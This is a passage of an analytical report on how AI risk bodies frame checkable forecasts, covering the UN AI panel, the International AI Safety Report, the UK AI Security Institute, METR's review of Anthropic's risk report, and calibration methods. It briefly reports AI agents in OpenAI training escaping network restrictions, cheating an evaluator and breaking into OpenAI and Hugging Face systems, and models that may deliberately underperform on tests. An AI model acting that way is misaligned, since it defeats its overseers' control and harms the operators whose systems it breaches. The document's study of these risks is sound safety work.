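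When AI progresses this fast, misjudging the pace leads to larger forecasting errors than misjudging a task's difficulty. If a task turns out to be three times as long as a forecaster thought, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the forecast will be about 11 months too early. A forecaster who wrongly expects the doubling time to rise to two and a half years will be off by much more.

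Forecasters cannot extrapolate trends in areas that nobody has been measuring. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year, and it did. In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting no earlier than 2030, but a model had already done so in early 2025. The forecasts of job losses also lacked a long series of data, but they overestimated the losses.

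## What AI risk bodies publish now

AI risk bodies published many findings in 2026, but few forecasts that anyone could later check. Most of their statements describe what AI models can already do or warn of what they might do. Three of the main sources are the UN's scientific panel on AI, the International AI Safety Report and Britain's AI Security Institute.

### How each body reaches a finding

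The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July and a shorter brief in September. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to review existing research and leave out military AI. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General put forward a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

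No government can veto the panel's text. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The July report represents a "broad consensus", and members need not endorse every point. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting and answer to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the work.

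Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives them much more say over it than over the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years. The AI panel finished its first report about three months after its first meeting. It didn't need governments to agree to every sentence, a process that can weaken warnings, but it also postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

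The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had "full discretion" over the content, so the governments could advise but not veto. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the safety report for several of its findings. Agreement between the UN panel and the report is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

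The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science ministry, so it is less independent of government than the other two bodies. It has no appointed panel, and its own researchers test AI models directly. It relies on companies for access to unreleased models. The UN panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

### Eleven statements and what they lack

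The table sorts eleven statements by the seven kinds of claim. The statements were chosen to cover every kind, so they don't show how common each kind is. The House of Lords Library quotes two of them, one from the International AI Safety Report and one from the UK institute's *Frontier AI trends report* of December 2025.

| Kind of claim | Statement | Source | Could it be marked right or wrong? |
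|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Long-term developments include "self-organizing and self-improving agents" | UN panel, July | It could prove right but never wrong, because "long-term" has no end date |
| Feasibility | Some systems "have begun to display rudimentary versions of some oversight undermining capabilities" | Safety report | Only with a list of the systems and a test for "rudimentary" |
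| Timing | At the present pace, AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take a human programmer days or weeks | UN panel, July | Not without a date and a success rate |
| Quantity | The length of certain software tasks that AI can do "has been doubling every four to seven months" | UN panel, July | Yes, as a measurement of the past |
| Quantity | Some of the capabilities "required for AI models to evade human control are improving" | UK institute | Hardly, since a small improvement in a few of them would be enough |
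| Quantity | Experts' median for the US is an "AI contribution to total factor productivity of roughly 1.2% (annualized) by 2030" | UN panel, July | Yes, after 2030, if the panel clarifies what the figure measures |
| Adoption | "Over a billion people now use conversational AI weekly" | UN panel, July | Yes, if companies count users in the same way |
| Effect | "Without these investments, AI risks widening inequality, displacing workers" | UN panel, July | No, it lacks a date, an amount and a level of investment |
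| Rare disaster | Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | UN panel, July | No, it lacks a probability and a period |
| Rare disaster | "It does not predict severe loss of control" | UN panel, September | There is no forecast to mark |
| Attention | On the AI supply chain, "further investigation is needed to better understand its full impacts" | UN panel, July | Not as true or false, but later events could show whether it deserved study |

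The productivity figure, which the panel took from a survey of economists and other experts, is the only forecast in the table with both a number and a date. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution in the text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote. A scorer would need to know which one the experts forecast, because statistical agencies publish total growth, while AI's share of it is very hard to measure.

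The panel's outlook covers the short, medium and long term but gives no years for any of them. A Japanese Delphi survey would have asked respondents in which period they expected each development. The difference is partly due to the panel's mandate to synthesise existing research, which makes it easier for the panel to report other people's forecasts than to make its own.

The doubling time comes from METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. According to the chart in the July report, task length doubled every 6.6 months at first and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. The two ends of the "four to seven months" range give very different forecasts. Over three years, task length would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months and 512-fold if it doubled every four.

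The claim also became broader as it spread. The panel had limited it to "certain software tasks", but *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reported in its summary line that "AI task complexity" was doubling. The panel is partly to blame because it used "complexity" in a chart caption, though the caption also mentioned software and research. Without the panel's limit, readers could think that AI is improving just as fast at nursing or law, which METR's figures can't show.

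The panel's statements about disaster are the hardest to use. In its press release on the September brief, the panel says it doesn't predict severe loss of control and doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is sound, because a short record without a disaster can't confirm that the risk is low, and capable AI agents have an even shorter record than reactors had in 1975. But according to the panel's web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability or timing for severe loss of control, so neither a disaster nor a decade without one could show that the panel was wrong.

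Bengio's statement on the July report has the same problem. He said that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That would be true whether the chance of such harm were one in two or one in a million, and a finance minister deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which is closer.

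### Measurements also go out of date

A measurement records what a model did under stated conditions, so others can check it right away. The UN panel reports that AI models in 2026 reproduced known software flaws in 83.1% of the 1,507 tasks in the CyberGym test, up from 22.6% a year earlier. This figure is useful without a forecast, but readers often treat such results as a guide to what AI will be able to do next year.

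The UK institute's tests show how quickly that can go wrong. Its researchers build simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and test whether an AI model can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended range. By December the institute had reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range in every run they completed. The designers had hardened that network and not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

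An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the same range. That result is still correct, but anyone who took it to mean that such networks were safe from AI would have been wrong within months. A finding about "current models" therefore needs a date and the models' names.

The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber abilities, but the test doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company.

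Tests are also better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time. The UN panel warns that models may also recognise a test and deliberately perform worse. It is suitably cautious about the results of a test of AI research skills, in which AI agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since the test.

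### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies publish risk claims too, and METR reviewed one of them in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that the models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

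METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version could tell.

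METR's reasons for agreeing that the risk is low matter more than its agreement. If the risk is low because the models are too weak, the finding will become outdated as they improve, and the UK institute's results suggest that this could take only months. A finding based on strong safeguards might last longer. It is also hard to score the accuracy of a "low" rating without a number.

As in the Lewis review of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the most useful finding was about the quality of the evidence, and a reader who looked only for the conclusion about the risk would have missed it.

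METR's work also underlies several official findings about AI agents. The UN panel's doubling time comes from METR, and the September brief draws on a METR investigation. An error in METR's methods could therefore affect findings that look independent.

### Critics and defenders of the UN panel

The September brief describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and cheated an evaluator. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The UN panel considers this one of the clearest real-world warnings of how people could lose control of AI.

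Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, blame the company for what the panel treats as misalignment. They argue that agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules will take harmful shortcuts. In their view, corporate liability is already enough reason to act, without contested claims about human extinction. They also object to the panel's language, such as its statement that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the July report. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI mentioned "human-defined objectives", while the panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor developers.

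The critics have a point about emphasis, but the panel didn't ignore the companies. Its press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the break-in. The brief also explains, in a passage Tucker and colleagues quote, that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from corporate choices.

Companies could test part of this dispute by counting attempted as well as successful break-ins. If poor security was the main problem, better isolation should largely solve it, but if training gives agents unintended goals, they will keep trying to get out of well-isolated tests. The results would not settle who is responsible, since companies also design the training.

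Other critics question the panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed. The US government called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection wasn't transparent. These objections imply different biases. Company staff might play down the dangers of their employers' products, while Salvaggio thinks Bengio's concern about existential risk has shaped the panel's view of AI.

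Defenders tend to judge the panel by how useful it is to governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. The panel's co-chairs describe the July report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. This is a reasonable defence. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, and many of them could not produce such a review themselves. The July report also lists questions that the panel can't yet answer, such as how much AI increases the risk of deliberately created pandemics.

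A shared summary can still be wrong, so it helps that the panel has made some of its changes easy to follow. It plans to update the September brief and keep earlier versions on the same page. According to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, so readers will soon be able to compare two annual reports.

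## How AI risk bodies should frame their forecasts

An AI risk body doesn't need new science to make its forecasts checkable. It needs to word them differently and keep a record, and the older assessments suggest how:

1. State capability, timing, adoption and harm as separate claims, because experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, as Fye and colleagues found.
2. Give each claim a date, a test and a probability. Of 3,622 forecasts in a set of intelligence reports, researchers could code only 2,013, according to *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*.
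3. Publish the individual answers and the reasons for them beside the median, which may have hidden a well-informed minority on cloning in Japan's survey.
4. Print a plain trend forecast next to the experts' forecast. Albright found that the best forecasts of 1967 rested on sustained trends, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat simple trend extension.
5. Where policy could change the outcome, make the forecast conditional and say how likely the condition is. The US Energy Information Administration underestimated wind and solar power partly because Congress kept extending tax credits.
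6. Log misses as well as hits, since the Army's experts found 22 entries missing from *STAR 21* that no hit rate would have shown.
7. Revise often, because findings about AI models have gone out of date within months.
8. Name outside scorers in advance. Japan's panels judged old surveys while they were preparing the next one.

No single body has to do all of this. Britain's AI Security Institute could easily forecast the results of its own tests, and the UN panel might commission forecasts from outsiders and print them in an annex.

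### Putting numbers beside the words

Public bodies tend to express probabilities in words, and several have published tables that define the words, but the definitions differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60% to 90% for NATO.

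Many readers don't follow the tables. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested IPCC sentences on people in 24 countries, who took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the error and made interpretations more similar across languages, which should be useful to a UN panel.

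Numbers also helped readers understand intelligence reports. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US reports and asked what range of probabilities the analysts had meant. The readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average when the sentences used words alone, and by 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table of official ranges made little difference. In the IPCC experiment, people had opened such a link only one time in eight.

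Specialists also misread probability words. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and the lowest answer was 8%. Some may have felt that even a 10% chance of an avalanche is high. Experts on AI catastrophe could easily use "likely" in the same way, and their readers wouldn't know how low a probability they meant.

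EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers agree in criticising the use of probability words without numbers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends always printing a numerical range with the word, using ranges that don't overlap, and letting experts give a narrower range when the evidence allows it.

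Verbal labels for probability work for ordinary forecasts but not for rare disasters. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers everything below 10%, so a 6% risk and a 1% risk can carry the same label. An AI risk body should state the probability of such disasters as a number.

An AI risk body should also state separately how good its evidence is. The IPCC uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence (*Uncertainty*, 2022). American intelligence agencies often blur the two. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian election interference defined a set of probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements, which gave only "high" or "moderate" confidence. "About 30%, on weak evidence" is longer, but it tells a minister both how likely the event is and how strong the evidence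 is.

### A vague sentence about cyberattacks, rewritten

Take an invented sentence of a familiar type: "AI may soon enable serious cyberattacks on essential services." It combines a claim about what AI can do with claims about what attackers will do and how much damage will follow. A body could split it up like this at the end of 2026:

| Kind of claim | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 31 December 2027, an AI model that anyone can download will break into a named test network in at least five of ten tries, without human help | 80% |
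| Adoption (by attackers) | By the same date, the cybersecurity agency of one of ten listed countries will publicly report that an AI agent carried out most of the steps in a break-in at a power, water or hospital operator | 40% |
| Harm | By the same date, such a break-in will cut off power, water or emergency care for at least 10,000 people for a day or more | 5% |

The probabilities are invented, but the first could start from a real trend. The AI Security Institute found that recent downloadable models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which beat the institute's hardest network, was in use by September 2026, so the trend suggests that a downloadable model will beat that network by about April 2027. The gap may be wider on the hardest tests, which is a reason to say 80% instead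 of 95%.

The numbers also have to be consistent. A harmful break-in would also count towards the second claim, so 5% and 40% imply a one-in-eight chance of that much damage if a break-in is reported. If the panel thinks one in eight is far too high, it should change one of the figures before publishing.

The table gives each claim's Brier score (lower is better) under four invented outcomes.

| What happens by the end of 2027 | Capability | Adoption | Harm | Average |
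|---|---|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model passes the test, but no agency reports an attack | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| A model passes, and an agency reports an attack that does little damage | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| A model passes, and an attack cuts off a city's water for two days | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| None of it happens | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Whoever wrote the original sentence could claim to have been right in the first three cases and ask for more time in the fourth.

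The second and third claims depend partly on how well operators defend themselves. If a security law might take effect in March 2027, for example, the body could put the chance of harm at 5% without the law and 2% with it. Scorers would then use only the figure that applies, so a warning wouldn't count as an error if it persuaded parliament to pass the law. Parliament could also see from the two figures that the body expects the law to cut the risk by 60%.

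### Revising forecasts, and scoring every version

The most direct recommendation for frequent revision comes from a study by ECRI Institute, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology. Jeffrey Lerner and two colleagues compared forecasts the institute had published between 2007 and 2010 on four expensive technologies with its updates from late 2013 and 2014, after the technologies had entered clinical care. The four were single-room proton beam therapy, three-dimensional breast imaging, heart valve replacement through a catheter, and robot-assisted cancer surgery.

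ECRI Institute (2015) reported that 15 of 20 early predictions were accurate. The errors all concerned two of the technologies, which had more variables that changed over time. Lerner concluded that revising forecasts often could improve accuracy, especially for complex technologies that change how doctors treat a disease. He was also surprised that so few forecasters examine their own work.

This is fairly weak evidence. ECRI's staff judged their own forecasts by comparing them with their own later forecasts instead of with measured results. Even if the 20 predictions were independent, a hit rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The study also did not compare frequently revised forecasts with unrevised ones. Lerner's advice is a sensible inference from the reasons the early predictions failed.

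The case for revising forecasts is stronger for AI because the field moves faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, AI researchers and his own article had all predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. In 2010, the National Research Council criticised a British scanning system for leaving long gaps between forecasts. It seems reasonable to revise claims about capabilities every quarter and after any major surprise. Revisions to claims about jobs or productivity can wait for the yearly statistics.

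Revision makes it easy to inflate a score, though, even by accident. A body that gives an event 20% for eleven months and 95% in the twelfth, just before it happens, gets an almost perfect score of 0.0025 if scorers look only at the last version. Averaged over the year, its score is 0.59, which is very poor. So the body has to keep every version with its date, and scorers should average over the whole period the question was open.

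A review of medical forecasts offers a useful model for using outside judges and recording missed developments. In 2001 a panel predicted breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years, and in 2017 a different group of clinicians judged the results. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reports that 15 of the 17 predictions were close to correct or at least went in the right direction, two were wrong, and three breakthroughs happened that nobody had predicted. "In the right direction" is a generous standard, but the paper also reports the three missed breakthroughs, which a hit rate of 88% alone would have hidden. An AI risk body could ask people who haven't read its forecasts to list the year's ten most important developments, then check how many it had foreseen.

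### How many claims it takes to see overconfidence

A few results can't show whether a body is overconfident. If it gives *n* independent claims the same probability *p*, the share that come true will vary by chance, and the typical size of that variation is the standard error:

**Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

If a body assigns 80% probability to each of 20 claims, the standard error of the share that come true is 9 percentage points. If only 14 of them come true, or 70%, the body may just have been unlucky. Statisticians usually start to suspect something other than luck when the gap reaches two standard errors, which here is 18 points.

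| The body says 80%, but the true rate is | Claims for the gap to equal two standard errors | Claims for a four-in-five chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | about 40 |
| 70% | 64 | about 140 |
| 75% | 256 | about 540 |

The figures in the last column are larger because the observed share also varies around the true rate. With 64 claims and a true rate of 70%, the observed gap will be smaller than two standard errors about half the time.

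Claims about AI also tend to come true or fail together. If they fall into groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the body needs three times as many claims as it would if they were independent. It can collect enough claims sooner by pooling those with different probabilities, asking about cybersecurity, biology and jobs as well as test scores, and using the same questions as other institutes.

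Institutions can produce numbers like these. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 numerical forecasts that one Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The sample was large enough for Mandel and Barnes to detect a bias of about 8 percentage points toward underconfidence. They left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous.

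Moving each forecast further from 50% to correct for underconfidence cut the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The correction was tuned on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones, but an AI risk body with a few hundred scored claims could try it.

### Deciding about disasters that nobody can score

No institute will ever have a scoring record on catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Officials still have to decide what to spend on preventing them, and they can use a simple rule:

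**Act if probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost**

The Forecasting Research Institute started publishing probabilities for this kind of event in September 2026. On its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), four AI models forecast the chance of a catastrophe on that scale with AI as the direct cause. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. On a similar question, human experts put the chance at 2%.

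For smaller events, the institute treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the deaths of 830 million people would be a loss of about $1,800 trillion. In a hypothetical comparison, a worldwide testing programme costs $10 billion and prevents 1% of that loss, while a long slowdown of AI development costs $10 trillion and prevents 10%.

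| Probability of catastrophe by 2050 | Expected benefit of testing (cost $10 billion) | Expected benefit of the slowdown (cost $10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (lowest model) | $270 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| 2% (human experts) | $360 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| 6% (median of the models) | $1,080 billion | $10.8 trillion |
| 7.5% (highest model) | $1,350 billion | $13.5 trillion |

The testing programme is worth its cost at any probability above 0.056%, so the forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect whether to run it. The slowdown is worth its cost only if the probability is above 5.6%. Whether to adopt it therefore depends on which forecasters are right, and better forecasts would be worth a lot of money.

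The share of the loss prevented matters as much as the probability, because the rule multiplies them. If testing prevented only 0.01% of the loss, it would be justified only if the probability of catastrophe were at least 5.6%. Experts argue about that probability far more than about how much any measure would reduce it. RAND makes the related point that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. The required probability also depends on whose losses are counted. A country with 1% of the world's people that paid for the whole testing programme and counted only its own losses would also need a probability of 5.6%, which is a good reason for countries to share the cost.

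With a loss this large, a measure can pass the rule at a probability too small for anyone to tell from zero. Officials should therefore be suspicious of any measure that passes only because someone estimated the probability at one in 50,000 instead of one in 500,000. They also can't fund everything that passes, so they should compare measures by benefit per dollar.

RAND recommends using forecasts to build scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. That is good advice for cheap precautions such as the testing programme, but it doesn't work for the slowdown, where someone has to decide whether the risk is nearer 2% or 8%.

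### Early signs

A body can't score a forecast of catastrophe, but it can score forecasts of things that would probably happen first. Suppose a panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%. It picks a sign that people could check by 2030, such as an AI agent running outside its developer's control for a month before anyone shuts it down. The panel thinks the sign would appear in 80% of futures that lead to catastrophe and in 20% of the others. Then:

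**Chance if the sign appears = (0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 7.5%**

If the sign doesn't appear, the same calculation gives 0.5%. In the example above, seeing the sign would justify the slowdown. The panel has also committed itself to a forecast that outsiders can score in 2030, since its figures imply a 21% chance that the sign will appear. Nobody can check the 80% directly, so the method works best where people understand how the disaster would come about.

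RAND proposes two triggers for reassessing plans: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first could be scored if it specified a list of projects and a success rate. The second is much harder to score, because "substantially" needs a definition and only the AI companies have the data. RAND wants the companies to monitor this automation in a standard way. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so forecasters who base a claim on a benchmark should also name its replacement.

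AI progress by itself may be a weak sign of catastrophic risk. When the institute asked each of its four models to assume that AI would score unusually high on a general capability index in March 2027, their forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

Smaller accidents may be a better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions to its expert panel about smaller harms from AI and financial losses from cybercrime, which are common enough to count. If attacks that cost $1 billion became ten times as frequent, most people would raise their estimate for attacks that cost $100 billion. This assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones. The Antarctic ozone hole shows that such an assumption can fail, because the panels had been modelling a slow loss with a different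 mechanism.

### Proposals from 2026

Interest in forecasting is growing among AI researchers and safety bodies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "risk analysis and prediction" among its priorities. RAND calls for independent checks of influential forecasting models, which would include testing their assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes. It also says forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

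AI models can now do the forecasting, which is the largest change since the older assessments. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs every week and covers many dates and levels of harm. A small institute could therefore publish an AI forecast beside every claim it makes.

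It should be careful not to overstate what that forecast shows. The models' track record comes from questions that have already been resolved, none of which was about 2050. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, the kind officials need most, as an open problem. At launch, all four of AIRO's models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the forecasts are less independent than the number of models suggests, and neither company is neutral on the dangers of AI. Adding models from other developers would help a little, but all of them would have been trained on much the same internet text.

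### Objections

Some intelligence specialists think a numerical probability gives a false impression of precision. Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook, asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such precision matters by rounding 888,328 forecasts about world politics and measuring how much accuracy they lost. Rounding to the seven phrases that US intelligence analysts use made Brier scores only 0.7% worse on average. Rounding to three levels, like low, medium and high, made them 12% worse. Superforecasters lost far more accuracy, with scores typically 55% worse at three levels. So Lowenthal is partly right, since seven well-defined categories are nearly good enough for most forecasters, but "low risk" and "high risk" lose a lot of information. The average forecast was only 76 days ahead, so the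 study doesn't show how precise anyone should be about 2050. For horizons that long, a body should publish the spread of individual answers and not just one number.

A body could also choose easy questions to improve its score. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) warned that the Canadian analysts weren't comparable to the political experts Tetlock had studied. A follow-up to the Canadian study found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy, and they did just as well on their reports' key judgements. But an AI institute that picks its own questions can't expect outsiders to trust that they aren't easy. It could let critics write a third of the questions, and it could report how far it beat the trend forecast, a measure that gives no extra credit for questions anyone could answer.

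The objection that officials feel most is political. If a body gives an attack a 10% chance and the attack happens, newspapers will say that it got the risk wrong. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, perhaps partly because they fear what a scorecard might show. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policy, which fits a fear of blame. A body can protect itself somewhat by publishing scores in batches and saying beforehand how many failures to expect. Of fifty independent claims at 80%, about ten should fail, and anything from five to fifteen would be unremarkable. That won't help much after a disaster, and the body would also need terms of office and funding that don't depend on recent press coverage.

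Publishing each member's forecast would expose disagreements on a panel that now issues joint conclusions, and a government that wants to do nothing could quote the lowest number. But members can agree on the questions, the tests and the evidence while giving different probabilities. RAND thinks it is more important for officials to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values than to have a consensus. The decision rule also shows when a disagreement wouldn't change the decision. A minister who quotes the lowest of the four models' estimates would still have to explain why the testing programme isn't worth $10 billion.

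Finally, a precise forecast could help attackers. A public forecast that a downloadable model will probably be able to break into a certain type of water plant by June gives criminals a target and a date. Forecasts about test networks carry much less of this risk, so they should make up most of what a body publishes on cyberattacks and weapons. The body can put the rest in a sealed file, lodge a dated copy with an auditor, and publish only the scores. Mandel and Barnes's Canadian study is a precedent. It published the accuracy of 1,514 intelligence forecasts but printed only a few examples, with the sensitive details removed.
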